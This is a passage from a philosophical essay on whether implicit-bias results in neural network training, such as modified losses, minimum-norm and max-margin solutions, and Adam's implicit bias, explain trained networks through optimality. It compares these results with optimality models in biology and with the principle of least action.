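This support is weaker than it looks, because the first method also takes many more steps per epoch, which could account for some or all of the difference. With Adam the gap was only 0.14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also show that random pieces make the variance penalty far smaller than more carefully chosen ones do, and they use this to explain why random pieces work better. Perhaps the penalty helps when it is small and hurts when it is large, but the modified loss gives no way to calculate the best amount. As it stands, the theory can therefore be used to explain a gain whether the penalty went up or down.

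### Adam can reward large gradients

Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. One setting, β, controls how long it remembers past gradients, and another, ρ, how long it remembers their squares. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the first correction. Through most of training with the full data set, the modified loss is approximately

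L + (η/2) [ (1+β)/(1−β) − (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) ] ‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The extra term is a penalty when β is larger than ρ. In practice ρ is usually the larger. With the common choices β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980, so the term rewards large gradients and impedes their reduction. At a step size of 0.001 its coefficient is −0.99, which is hard to think of as a small correction.

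The sign of the extra term can change during a run. Adam's formula includes a small constant, ε, to prevent division by zero. Once the gradients are small compared with √ε, as may happen late in training, the correction no longer depends on ρ, and the extra term becomes a penalty on ‖∇L‖², as in gradient descent. Between the early phase and this one, each parameter has its own multiplier, which depends on the current size of its gradient. Even in the simple early phase, Adam doesn't follow steepest descent on the modified loss, because it also rescales every component of the update.

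Cattaneo and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier and found that those with a stronger predicted reward for large gradients did worse on new images. So if we call the modified loss a hidden objective, minimizing that objective can make the network worse.

### The second correction is usually not a gradient

We can also cancel the error that remains after the first correction. Write f for −∇L, f′ for its matrix of first derivatives, and f″ for its second derivatives. The next term to add to the flow is η²f₂, with

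f₂ = (1/12)( f″(f, f) + 4f′f′f ).

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, derive the same term, written as

f₂ = −(1/3) H²∇L − (1/12) ∇³L(∇L, ∇L),

where ∇³L stands for the third derivatives of the loss. Including it reduces the error of one step to order η⁴. In the example with ηa = 0.1, the flow now multiplies w by 0.90002.

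For a modified loss to exist at this order, f₂ has to be the gradient of some function. We can test this by checking whether its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, as it must be for a gradient because the order in which we take partial derivatives makes no difference. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) uses the fact that any such matrix splits uniquely into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. For a gradient field, the antisymmetric part is zero.

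To apply the test, note that the gradient of ∇L·H∇L is 2H²∇L + ∇³L(∇L, ∇L). Hence

f₂ = −(1/12) ∇(∇L·H∇L) − (1/6) H²∇L.

The first piece is a gradient, so the second correction is a gradient only if H²∇L is too. When we differentiate H²∇L, every term is symmetric except possibly the product HK, where K is the derivative of the Hessian in the direction of the gradient. H and K are both symmetric, so their product is symmetric only if they commute. The second correction therefore comes from a modified loss only where the Hessian commutes with its derivative along the gradient.

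With a single parameter this always holds, since numbers commute. It also holds for any quadratic loss, because the Hessian is then constant and K is zero. In the quadratic case the later corrections are also gradients, and Rosca and colleagues give a formula for the complete flow, which passes exactly through the steps of gradient descent. For one weight, this flow multiplies w by exactly 1 − ηa in time η. The modified loss therefore works best in the examples that make it easiest to understand.

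The loss ½(ab − 1)² is a counterexample. At a = 2 and b = 1, the Hessian H has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4), and K has rows (4, 10) and (10, 4). The off-diagonal entries of HK are 22 and 52, so HK isn't symmetric, and H and K don't commute. They commute only where a² = b² or ab = 1. Every region of the plane contains points where they don't, so f₂ isn't the gradient of any function in any region.

Adding up the component of f₂ along a small loop near (2, 1) gives a nonzero total. If f₂ were the gradient of a function, the total would be zero, because it would equal the change in that function between the start and end of the loop, which are the same point. A modified loss that accounted for this correction would therefore need two different values at one point.

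The second correction isn't always negligible either. At (2, 1), it is about 4% as large as the first when η = 0.01, and about 43% as large when η = 0.1. Adding higher-order corrections doesn't generally give an exact answer, because the series usually diverges, as Rosca and colleagues point out.

### Two players with different losses

In two-player games, problems can arise as early as the first correction. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces artificial images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. The two train at the same time, each with its own loss. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives the correction for such pairs.

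In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the negative of the other's. When the players update simultaneously, each has its own modified loss, which penalizes the player's own squared gradient and rewards the opponent's. In a simple example, one player adjusts u to raise the product uv while the other adjusts v to lower it. Gradient flow circles the origin forever, so no function can keep decreasing along its path. Simultaneous gradient descent steps spiral outward, multiplying u² + v² by 1 + η² each time, and the two modified losses reproduce this growth to leading order.

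If the players' losses are neither equal nor opposite, this construction fails. Part of each player's correction comes from the other player's movement, and in general that part isn't a gradient in the player's own parameters. So at first order, there may be no modified loss for even one of the players.

Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, restored modified losses for these games and for minibatches taken in a fixed order. Backward error analysis determines the correction only at the point where a step begins, so they let the modified loss depend on that point as well as on the current parameters. For two successive minibatches, the new loss contains a term that is lower when the second gradient agrees with the first. This loss describes an individual run, without averaging.

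The drawback is that each step, or short series of steps, has a different loss, so this approach doesn't give a single function that training descends from beginning to end. Without some restriction on the losses, one could be found for any step, since movement in any direction v is steepest descent on the linear function −v·θ. Rosca and Deisenroth's choice of losses isn't completely arbitrary, because they use one formula throughout, and the formula is informative about how the order of the batches matters.

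### Objective for a flow, or for the steps?

Gradient descent with steps of size η is already steepest descent on L, so the modified loss appears only when we look for a smooth flow that passes through those steps.

In gradient descent with momentum, each step also continues part of the previous one. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, proved that, with a fixed loss and small enough steps, training quickly approaches a regime in which it is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. When they instead model training as a smooth flow, the first correction is a gradient but the second generally is not, just as without momentum, so the flow has only an approximate hidden objective.

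Moving against a field can also steadily lower a function when the field isn't a gradient. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) gives the example of the field (y, 2x), which isn't the gradient of any function, though moving against it lowers the product xy everywhere except at the origin. A quantity that falls along every path of a system until the system comes to rest is called a Lyapunov function. For small enough steps, the training loss L is a Lyapunov function for the flow with both corrections. Training therefore still has a direction despite the failure at second order, but we lose a function that accounts for how the path departs from gradient flow. Through that departure, the step size affects the choice among zero-loss solutions.

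How much this matters depends on what one uses the modified loss for. *Backward error analysis and the qualitative behaviour of stochastic optimization algorithms* (2023) notes that one can regard the first correction as the most important, since it captures the main deviation for small steps and finite times. That is a good reason to use it for predictions. In the model with weights a and b, it correctly predicts, before any training, that a larger step will lead to a flatter solution.

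It is a weaker reason to think that training has an objective we know only approximately. If that were so, a more accurate calculation should give a more accurate objective, but here the more accurate calculation follows the training path more closely and usually no longer describes descent on any function. The modified loss is therefore best understood as a summary of the main effect of the step size. Anyone who uses it to explain why two runs ended in different places has to show that the difference is an effect of order η, because at order η² there is generally no modified loss.

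## The view that these results restore explanation by optimality

On the hopeful view, we can again explain a trained network by saying that it is optimal, as long as we include a hidden objective as well as the loss. The network minimizes the loss and, among the solutions that tie on the loss, is optimal for the hidden objective.

Nobody seems to have defended this view in print as a thesis about explanation, so the argument for it here is a reconstruction. Machine-learning researchers often write that training "implicitly minimizes" some quantity, but that doesn't commit them to a view of what explains the result. Simon, Kunin and colleagues come close in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), where they ask whether deep networks minimize some precise notion of complexity among functions with low loss. They list this as an open problem and note that precise answers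 exist only for highly specific settings. They also ask whether minimizing complexity in this way would produce the sparse features and circuits that researchers find inside trained networks. If it did, a hidden objective might explain individual mechanisms as well as whole sets of weights.

The nearest precedent in philosophy compares training to the way scientists choose hypotheses. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that training rejects prediction rules that fit the data badly, while implicit regularization pushes the choice toward simpler rules. Fit and simplicity are the two criteria the hopeful view needs. But Buchholz and Raidl ask what kind of method machine learning follows, and they don't argue that a network has its features because those features are optimal.

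### The argument in four premises

1. The loss cannot explain why training ended at one zero-loss solution rather than another, because it ranks them equally.
2. For some combinations of model, loss and training procedure, there is a function R, which we can write down before training, such that training ends at the zero-loss solution where R is lowest, whatever the training data.
3. This follows from the update rule, so we have good reason to expect the same of runs that nobody has made yet.
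4. If a system predictably ends at the best of its options by a criterion stated in advance, then being best by that criterion explains why it ended there rather than at another option.

For these combinations, training therefore arrives at the selected solution because that solution is optimal for the loss and R together. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so in that case "zero-loss solution" has to mean "direction that classifies every training example correctly".

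The minimum-norm and max-margin theorems establish premise 2 for linear models. The premise may well be false of most networks, but a defender can limit the conclusion to cases where the premise has been proved.

Premise 3 is better supported than its counterpart in biology, the assumption that selection will take a population to the best trait. In Parker's model of the dung flies, this involves treating the population as infinite and inheritance as perfect. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, concedes that such assumptions are almost always inaccurate descriptions of what happened in the population. For a linear model, we can prove Premise 3 from the training code.

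The fourth premise is the weakest. It is a claim about what counts as an explanation, so no theorem about training can establish it. The argument depends on it even where the mathematics is complete.

### Equilibrium explanation

*Equilibrium explanation* (Sober 1983) provides the best-known support for premise 4. It discusses R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce males and females in equal numbers. If males are rarer, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren on average, and males become more common. If females are rarer, the same reasoning favours daughters. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal. Fisher's account shows that many different routes would have led to equal numbers, though it doesn't describe the route any particular population took. A detailed history of one population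 would leave out the fact that other routes would have had the same result.

A ball in a round basin is a simpler case. Wherever on the rim we release it, it comes to rest at the bottom.

The max-margin theorem fits this pattern well. From any starting point, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights toward the same direction. If the weights were rotated halfway through a run, further training would turn them back toward that direction.

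Least squares fits the equilibrium pattern of explanation less well, because the loss is shaped like a trough with a level floor. A ball released on the side rolls down to the floor, but where it stops along the trough depends on where it was released. In the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5, if we move the trained weights from (1, 2) to (3, 1), further training leaves them there. An equilibrium explanation can still cover many runs here, since the starts (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (2, 4) all lead to (1, 2) at any step size small enough for training to converge. But it has to include the starting point, as the hidden objective ‖w − w₀‖² does.

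An equilibrium also need not be an optimum. Rice notes that when a trait's success depends on what the rest of the population is doing, as it does for the sex ratio, the stable state may not maximize the quantity that the model counts as a payoff. Fisher's explanation works because equal numbers of males and females are stable. Similarly, one could explain a classifier's final direction by its stability under training, without mentioning the margin. So Sober's account shows that we can explain an outcome without tracing the path to it, but it doesn't show that the outcome's optimality explains it.

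### Changing the data

The margin adds a way to find the stable direction when the data change. With the label-signed examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the max-margin solution is (1, 0.5). If (0, 4) replaces (0, 2), the solution becomes (1, 0.25). Adding an example at (3, 3) to the original two leaves the solution the same, because (1, 0.5) already gives the new example a score of 4.5 and the margin problem requires only 1. A thousand copies of it would alter the path of training but not the limit. We can work this out by hand in a minute, without waiting for training to converge, which is very slow.

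The same goes for least squares. Training from the origin leads to the smallest-norm solution, which for one input x and target y is yx/‖x‖². The input (1, 2) with target 5 gives (1, 2). Doubling the target gives (2, 4), and changing the input to (3, 4) while keeping the target at 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

According to Rice, optimality models explain by showing this kind of dependence, because they show how the best option would change if the constraints and trade-offs were different. Rice argues that the dependence isn't causal. For example, foraging animals may face a trade-off between average energy intake and average risk from predators, but it would be odd to say that the trade-off pushes anything or happens before anything. Parker's model also doesn't describe any process that unfolds over time.

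Potochnik disagrees about causes. On Potochnik's account, an optimality model does describe a cause, namely the influence of natural selection on a trait, and deliberately leaves out the others. The omission can improve the explanation, as Potochnik, in *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence*, argues with the example of viruses that breed inside bacteria. New viruses accumulate in the host until they burst it. Waiting longer yields more offspring but delays the next generation. If p(A) is the number released after a breeding phase of length A, and T is the length of the rest of the life cycle, the best A is the one that maximizes

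ln p(A) / (T + A),

which has the same form as Parker's rate for the dung flies. The longer T is, the longer the virus should wait. Viruses with large and small genomes control the timing through different kinds of genetic factors, yet the same pattern holds for both. An explanation that listed the genes would wrongly suggest that the pattern depends on them.

Step size, momentum and the order of the examples are in the same position in linear least squares. They affect the path, and a full causal history of a run would include them, but the endpoint does not depend on them. An explanation that omits them also meets Potochnik's standard for adequacy, which the loss alone failed. Once we know the data, the starting point and the hidden objective, the step size adds no information about where a convergent run will end.

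When we check an explanation, we can't ignore a factor just because the explanation leaves it out. Potochnik stresses that whether an optimality model applies depends on causes that don't appear in it. The max-margin criterion, for example, doesn't include the update rule, yet it failed in Soudry and colleagues' experiment with Adam.

How much a defender of this view has to show depends on whether Rice or Potochnik is right. On Rice's account, R can explain the endpoint as long as the endpoint depends on the data in the way R describes, even if nothing in training lowers R. Potochnik's account requires R to represent a real influence on training, so a theorem about the endpoint alone may not be enough.

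### Two criteria at once

Somebody might object that a second criterion is a patch. Biologists combine criteria all the time, though. In a model that Rice takes from Parker and John Maynard Smith, a lapwing walks a few paces, stops and scans the ground for insects. A longer walk brings it to ground it hasn't already searched, but also costs more energy. If B(x) is the average food value gained by moving a distance x and C(x) the energy spent, the best distance maximizes

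E(x) = B(x) − C(x).

In least squares, the hidden objective is a small norm, and it matters only among solutions that already fit perfectly. Gradient descent therefore gives up no accuracy for a smaller norm, whereas a lapwing gives up some food to save energy. An explicit norm penalty with λ = 1 does give up accuracy, and ends at weights whose output is 4.17 instead of the target 5.

This strict order of priority helps the hopeful view. If the loss always comes first, a modeller can't adjust the relative weight of the two criteria to make the model match whatever happened.

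### Task constraints in networks and brains

A defender can also draw heavily on Cao and Yamins, whose main case is a surprising match between machines and animals. Researchers trained convolutional networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The networks' units predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, although nobody had trained them on neural recordings. Untrained and shallower networks predicted these responses less well. Cao and Yamins explain the match by their contravariance principle, which applies because recognizing objects is very hard.

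Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A is also a solution to B. By this definition, fitting the data with the smallest possible norm is harder than fitting the data. In the two-weight example, requiring the smallest norm cuts the set of solutions from a line to a single point. In the revised version of their paper, they add that the presence and strength of constraints explain why some outcomes are more likely than others. If so, a hidden objective that narrows the outcome to one point should explain more than the loss does.

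But the extra constraint comes from the learning rule, not the task. Cao and Yamins divide a trained network's origins into an architecture, an objective function and a learning rule, and the learning rule produces the small norm. A monkey has to recognize objects too, so any feature the task requires should turn up in both the monkey and the network. If a network has a feature only because gradient descent favours small norms, however, the monkey should have it only if its brain learns, or evolved, with a similar bias.

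Cao and Yamins also warn that an optimized system need not be optimal, since training may stop early or get stuck. For their purposes, a network that does the task well is good enough. The hopeful view requires more, because many networks may do well on R.

### Three claims of different strength

"Training minimizes R" can mean at least three things, which the theorems support to different degrees: that the selected solution is an optimum for R, that training moves toward that optimum, or that training selected the solution because it is optimal.

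| Setting | Is the endpoint an optimum? | Does training move toward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | Yes, it is the zero-loss solution nearest the start | Yes, but just as much toward every other zero-loss solution |
| Linear classifier with logistic or exponential loss | Yes, in the limit | Yes, from any start |
| Homogeneous networks with several layers | Not necessarily, since it may be only a stationary point | The smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow once the loss is low enough |
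| Modified loss for finite steps | It ranks no zero-loss solution above another | Training descends it approximately, to first order in the step size |

The entry for least squares needs some explanation. Let v be any zero-loss solution. Under gradient flow, the squared distance from the weights to v changes at the rate

d‖w − v‖²/dt = −2(w − v)·∇L = −2 Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and v has dropped out of the right-hand side. Training therefore approaches all zero-loss solutions equally, in terms of squared distance. As the weights in the example go from (0, 0) to (1, 2), their squared distance to (1, 2) falls from 5 to 0, to (3, 1) from 10 to 5, and to (5, 0) from 25 to 20. The nearest solution is the endpoint because its distance is the first to run out. At no stage does training head for it in preference to the others.

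Homogeneous networks have the opposite problem. The margin keeps improving, but it may stop short of the best possible value. The same happens in biology, and *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) gives a hypothetical example. Even if running on two legs would serve kangaroos better than hopping, they would be very unlikely to evolve it, because the first changes in that direction would make them worse at getting about. Optimality models therefore look for the best option near where a population already is. The theorem doesn't quite support a similar defense for deep networks, because a stationary point may have better points right beside it.

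The modified loss supports a more modest kind of explanation. Potochnik distinguishes using an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait (the strong use) from using it only to describe selection's influence correctly (the weak use). Potochnik argues that most biologists intend only the weak use. We can use the modified loss in the same way, to describe how the step size affects the outcome, which also depends on the starting point and the data.

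No theorem establishes that training selected a solution because it was optimal. The closest is Lyu and Li's inequality, which shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. But in their proof, the margin rises because turning the weights lowers the loss. Since every turn does both, the inequality doesn't establish that the weights turn because the margin grows rather than because the loss falls. Whether such optima are adaptations depends partly on whether anything in training could count as selection for a larger margin.

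### Were the other solutions ever available?

Premise 4 looks most doubtful in least squares, even though the theorem there is the cleanest. Novick separates the question of why a trait evolved rather than other available variants from the question of why it evolved rather than unavailable ones. An optimality model can explain only why the trait evolved rather than the available variants, because it excludes the unavailable ones from the start.

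In the two-weight example, training from the origin can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and exactly one of these fits the data. It cannot reach the solutions (3, 1) and (5, 0). If we restrict the options to those the system could reach, as biologists do with developmental constraints, the loss has a single minimum, at (1, 2), and there is no tie for a hidden objective to break. "It has the lowest loss of all the weights that training could reach" is a good optimality explanation, and it doesn't mention the norm. The solution does predictably have the smallest norm, a criterion stated in advance, but it was the only solution that training could reach.

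A defender can accept this and still say that explanation by optimality works, with the learning rule as a constraint instead of a second criterion. This claim is weaker than the original because it doesn't require a hidden objective.

The max-margin classifier doesn't have this problem, because restricting the options to what training can reach still leaves many directions to rank by margin. With the examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), any direction in which both weights are positive classifies the data correctly. Gradient flow from zero passes through many of these directions as the ratio w₂/w₁ falls from 2 toward 0.5.

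There is also independent evidence about the process, which Rice considers essential because an accurate model might be only a device for making predictions. For the classifier, the evidence is that the smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow once the loss is low enough. For least squares from the origin, however, the norm rises throughout training, even though the final solution is the one that minimizes it. The max-margin theorem is therefore a better starting point for defending the hopeful view than least squares, where most introductions to the subject begin.

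## The view that a hidden objective only relabels the dynamics

A sceptic can accept every theorem about norms and margins and still doubt that any of them explains a trained network. In each case, mathematicians worked out where the update rule leads and then found a function that is lowest there. The rule already determines the outcome, so on this view, calling the function an objective only renames the outcome.

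### A penalty that is never wrong

Part of the doubt arises because such a function is easy to construct. Shamir and Vardi (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, note that one can always define a penalty that is 0 for whatever parameters gradient flow returns on a data set and 1 for all others. In the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5, training from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8). If R is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else, then training has minimized R. The same construction works for a procedure that chooses among the zero-loss solutions according to the digits of π.

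Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) make the related point in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* that almost any plausible algorithm can be called implicitly biased on a given distribution of data. For example, an algorithm that keeps its weights inside a ball of radius 1 is biased toward that ball. But in some learning problems, weights inside the ball can fit the training examples and still do badly on new ones, so this bias can't explain why the algorithm does well.

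The obvious reply is to require that R not depend on the data. If the target rises from 5 to 10, the point (3.4, 0.8) no longer fits, so the penalty that singles it out is useless and can be repaired only by running training again. Minimizing the squared distance from (3, 0) among the points that fit gives the new endpoint, (4.4, 2.8), without another run.

This requirement allows another trivial case, since every zero-loss solution minimizes a constant function. Dauber and colleagues exclude constants. They also exclude functions that penalize only scattered points that training happens to miss, reasoning that a small change to a penalized point should not remove the penalty.

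Dauber and colleagues then propose a test of whether R explains good performance on new data. R passes if we can expect good performance from any weights that do at least as well as the trained ones on both the training loss and R. Otherwise, the explanation needs some further property of the problem. A constant R usually fails, because every zero-loss solution then qualifies. The 0-or-1 penalty passes for the data set it came from, because only the trained weights qualify. The test therefore works only if R can't be fitted to the sample. Dauber and colleagues also impose this restriction, letting R depend on the distribution of the data but not on the particular examples drawn.

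Shamir and Vardi leave room for a penalty that depends on the data in some simple way. A reasonable standard for "simple" is that one can evaluate the penalty without training the network. The 0-or-1 penalty doesn't meet this standard, because its definition contains the training procedure. The norm and the margin do meet it, so the charge of triviality doesn't apply to them.

### Steepest descent on almost anything

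A subtler version of the objection applies to the theorems about paths. The modified loss is supposed to be an objective because training follows its steepest descent, but the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the same method gives a different route up the same mountain.

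They also give a numerical example in which the cost is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. Gradient flow on x brings it to 1.61 at time 0.25. If we run gradient flow on the square root of x instead, x reaches 1.07 at the same time. Both flows converge to 1, and the cost is the same function of the state in both.

A metric makes the choice of ruler explicit. It assigns to each point θ a symmetric matrix M(θ), and a small displacement v then has squared length v·Mv, which must be positive unless v is zero. Steepest descent on a function V under this metric is

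dθ/dt = −M⁻¹∇V,

which is ordinary gradient flow when M is the identity matrix.

Suppose a flow has a strict Lyapunov function V, which falls wherever the flow is moving. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012) that, away from its rest points, the flow is steepest descent on V under a suitable metric. An appendix by Surace and colleagues describes how to build one. Steepest descent runs at right angles to the level sets of V, the surfaces on which V is constant, so we define the metric to make the flow do the same. We also set the squared length of the flow's velocity equal to the rate at which V falls, and measure lengths within each level set however we like. These choices make the flow steepest descent by definition.

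Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the idea to learning rules and write out the matrix. If g is the update and y = −∇L, they take

M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying g by the sum gives zero, so Mg = y, and therefore g = −M⁻¹∇L. The construction requires only that y·g be positive, meaning that the update lowers the loss. It even covers rules that sometimes raise the loss, provided the loss falls over some longer window, because its average over that window can then serve as V.

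This rules out very little because, as Surace and colleagues note, a smooth Lyapunov function exists for any stable set that attracts its surroundings. Any system that reliably settles down, such as a cooling cup of coffee, therefore follows steepest descent on some function, at least until it comes to rest. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) puts gradient descent, Adam and natural selection into one form, with a force, a metric, and a bias term that covers momentum. This form may well help in comparing algorithms, but because it fits all of them, it can't be evidence that any one of them has a hidden objective.

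Surace and colleagues conclude that a free choice of metric lowers a theory's predictive power. Specifying a metric on n parameters takes n(n + 1)/2 functions, which is three for two weights and about 500 billion for a million. Unless these functions are fixed beforehand, the claim that a brain performs gradient descent on a known cost function only weakly constrains the path its weights take.

### A spiral that is steepest descent until it stops

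A flow in the plane shows both how the construction works and where it breaks down:

x′ = −x + y

y′ = −x − y

The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′ = −2(x² + y²), so it falls steadily. Meanwhile the point circles the origin clockwise once every 2π units of time. We can take V = ½(x² + y²) as the Lyapunov function.

At (1, 0) the velocity is (−1, −1) and −∇V is (−1, 0). With u = (1, −1), the formula of Shoji and colleagues gives a matrix M with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and multiplying the velocity by M gives −∇V. At (0, 1), with u = (1, 1), the rows of M are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The spiral is steepest descent on V when distance is measured using M, which changes from point to point.

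The same calculation at (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) gives the same two matrices. However close we come to the origin, the metric still goes through its full range of values on every turn, so it has no single limit there. A different choice of u doesn't help. Near the origin, a continuous metric is approximately a constant matrix M₀, and ∇V is approximately H times the position, where H is the Hessian of V at the origin. The matrix of the flow would then be −M₀⁻¹H, which has only real eigenvalues because M₀ is positive definite and H is symmetric. But the matrix of the spiral, with rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), has eigenvalues −1 ± i.

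Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves this for every twice-differentiable Lyapunov function, so replacing V with another such function does not avoid the problem either. Real eigenvalues correspond to directions along which a system can approach rest in a straight line, and a spiral has no such directions.

McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, write a flow as L∇V, where L is now a matrix that need not be symmetric. This form does cover the spiral, including its rest point. For the spiral, L has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). It is the sum of a part that pulls the point straight inward and a part, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), that turns the point without changing V. So V accounts for the shrinking but not for the turning, which the metric construction hides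 in the metric.

The sceptic may answer that training stops after a finite time and rarely reaches exact rest, so a failure there hardly matters. That is fair, but we can also measure how much the ruler has to distort. Shoji and colleagues show that if ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the mildest possible metric has a condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, of

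(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|).

This number is 1 for ordinary gradient descent and about 5.8 everywhere on the spiral, where ψ is 45 degrees. When ψ is 89 degrees, it is about 13,000. Anyone who describes a learning rule as steepest descent could report this number alongside the claim.

### Fixing the ruler or the function

The same dynamics may be steepest descent on several objectives, even if every metric used is legitimate. Suppose two numbers each move toward the other at a rate equal to the difference between them. This is ordinary gradient flow on half the squared difference. Mangesius and Delvenne (2015), in *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, show that under other metrics it is also steepest descent on the sum of squared distances from the average and, if the numbers are probabilities, on their relative entropy (a measure of how far one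 distribution is from another) with respect to equal shares. They prove this for a family of functions, one for each strictly convex function of a single variable. Watching the two numbers converge therefore cannot show which of these functions the process is "really" minimizing.

In machine learning, though, the code determines the metric. Gradient descent subtracts the plain list of partial derivatives, so it uses ordinary distance between the stored parameters. Surace and colleagues explain that once the metric is given, one can check whether a flow is the gradient of some function, and that any such function is unique up to an added constant. The symmetry test for the corrections to gradient flow was such a check. The first correction passes and the second usually fails, so the existence of a modified loss at first order is a real finding.

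If we again allowed any metric, the second-order flow would count as steepest descent on the training loss by the 2012 theorem, because the training loss falls along the flow when the steps are small enough. But the objective would then be the training loss itself, and the metric would contain the whole effect of the step size, so no hidden objective would explain that effect.

Alternatively, we can fix the function and ask whether any metric makes the dynamics gradient descent on it, including at rest points. Surace and colleagues give the example of x′ = −x with the function x⁴, which decreases along the flow. The metric would have to be 4x², which is not a valid metric at the origin because it is zero there. For the function x², the metric would be the constant 2.

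Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, give exact conditions for the general case and discuss random processes that jump between a finite number of states. If such a process can get from any state to any other, the relative entropy between its current distribution and its long-run distribution always falls. But the process is steepest descent on that entropy only if it is reversible, which means that in the long run jumps from one state to another are as frequent as jumps back. A process that goes round three states in one direction is not reversible. Its probabilities spiral toward one third each, and no metric makes them a gradient flow of the relative entropy. So if someone names a function first, their claim that it is the objective can be false.

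### Does the norm explain the updates?

Even if R is simple, independent of the data and correct, the sceptic can still object that its minimization is a result of the training dynamics and doesn't explain them. In least squares, the endpoint has the smallest norm because the updates stay in the span of the data, and the norm of the endpoint plays no part in keeping them there.

Shamir and Vardi consider a single neuron that passes w·x through a strictly monotonic function. They prove that if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. Their proof first states the conditions that identify the nearest solution, then uses the gradient to show that the endpoint meets them. The monotonic function rescales the terms of each update, but the updates stay in the span of the data, as in least squares, and no step of the procedure uses the norm.

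Changing the update rule also supports this view. In the two-weight example, suppose w₁ takes steps four times as large as the gradient prescribes, while w₂ is updated as before. From the origin, every update is now a multiple of (4, 2), and training ends at (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). Changing the rule has also changed the hidden objective to w₁²/4 + w₂², which is smallest at the new endpoint among the solutions that fit the data. We could not have moved the endpoint by changing the hidden objective on its own, because the code doesn't contain it as a separate objective. Philosophers of science discuss a similar asymmetry between a flagpole and its shadow. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

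A defender can point out that the new objective was predictable. It is the sum of the squared weights, each divided by its step multiplier, and this formula works for any fixed positive multipliers and any data that the model can fit. Someone could also solve for the smallest-norm solution directly, without gradient steps, and get the same weights as training from the origin. The two procedures share no updates, so the span of the updates can't fully explain why they agree.

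This seems right, but it doesn't address why a particular least-squares run ended where it did. The direct calculation minimizes the norm because someone chose that objective, whereas in gradient descent the minimum norm is a consequence of the updates. Geometry guarantees that the two methods give the same result, which is useful to know, but that doesn't make the norm a cause of where gradient descent ends. The sceptic therefore has the stronger argument about the individual run.

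The margin is a harder case for the sceptic. With the exponential loss, each example's contribution to the update depends on its current score. If someone moved the weights during a run so that one example lay much closer to the boundary, that example would dominate the next updates, which would push it away again. The distances that define the margin therefore affect training. The sceptic can say that they matter only because the loss depends on them, but training in least squares never responds to the norm in this way.

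### The parallel with least action

Physicists and philosophers have had this argument before. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light between air and water from the principle that light takes the path of least time. Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected that the principle was moral rather than physical and could not cause anything in nature, since light would have to know where it was going. In the 1740s Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed a principle of least action for mechanics and took it as evidence of a wise creator.

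In its modern form, the action of a particle that no force acts on is its kinetic energy added up over time. A one-kilogram mass that covers one metre in one second at constant speed has an action of 0.5 joule-seconds. If it travels at 0.5 metres per second for the first half-second and 1.5 metres per second for the next, the action is 0.625 joule-seconds. Constant speed gives the least action of all the ways to make the trip in that time, and a free particle also keeps a constant speed under Newton's laws. The two approaches still agree when forces act, but the true path may only make the action stationary instead of minimal.

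Some deny that the principle explains anything. They say that forces acting from moment to moment produce the path, and that the action merely summarizes it. They add that the calculation needs the final position as an input, which is a problem if the final position is what we want to explain. Defenders reply that one form of principle covers mechanics, optics and electromagnetism, and that symmetries of the action lead directly to conservation laws. They also cite Richard Feynman's formulation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible path contributes to the result, and the contributions cancel except near paths where the action is stationary. In this formulation, the alternative paths help produce the outcome.

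A hidden objective such as ‖w − w₀‖² improves on the action in one respect, because it predicts the endpoint from only the starting point and the data. It also doesn't just relabel the dynamics, since it discards most of them and keeps the part that matters for the endpoint. The action principle is equivalent to the equations of motion, but nobody could recover the step size, the momentum or the path of training from the smallest-norm principle.

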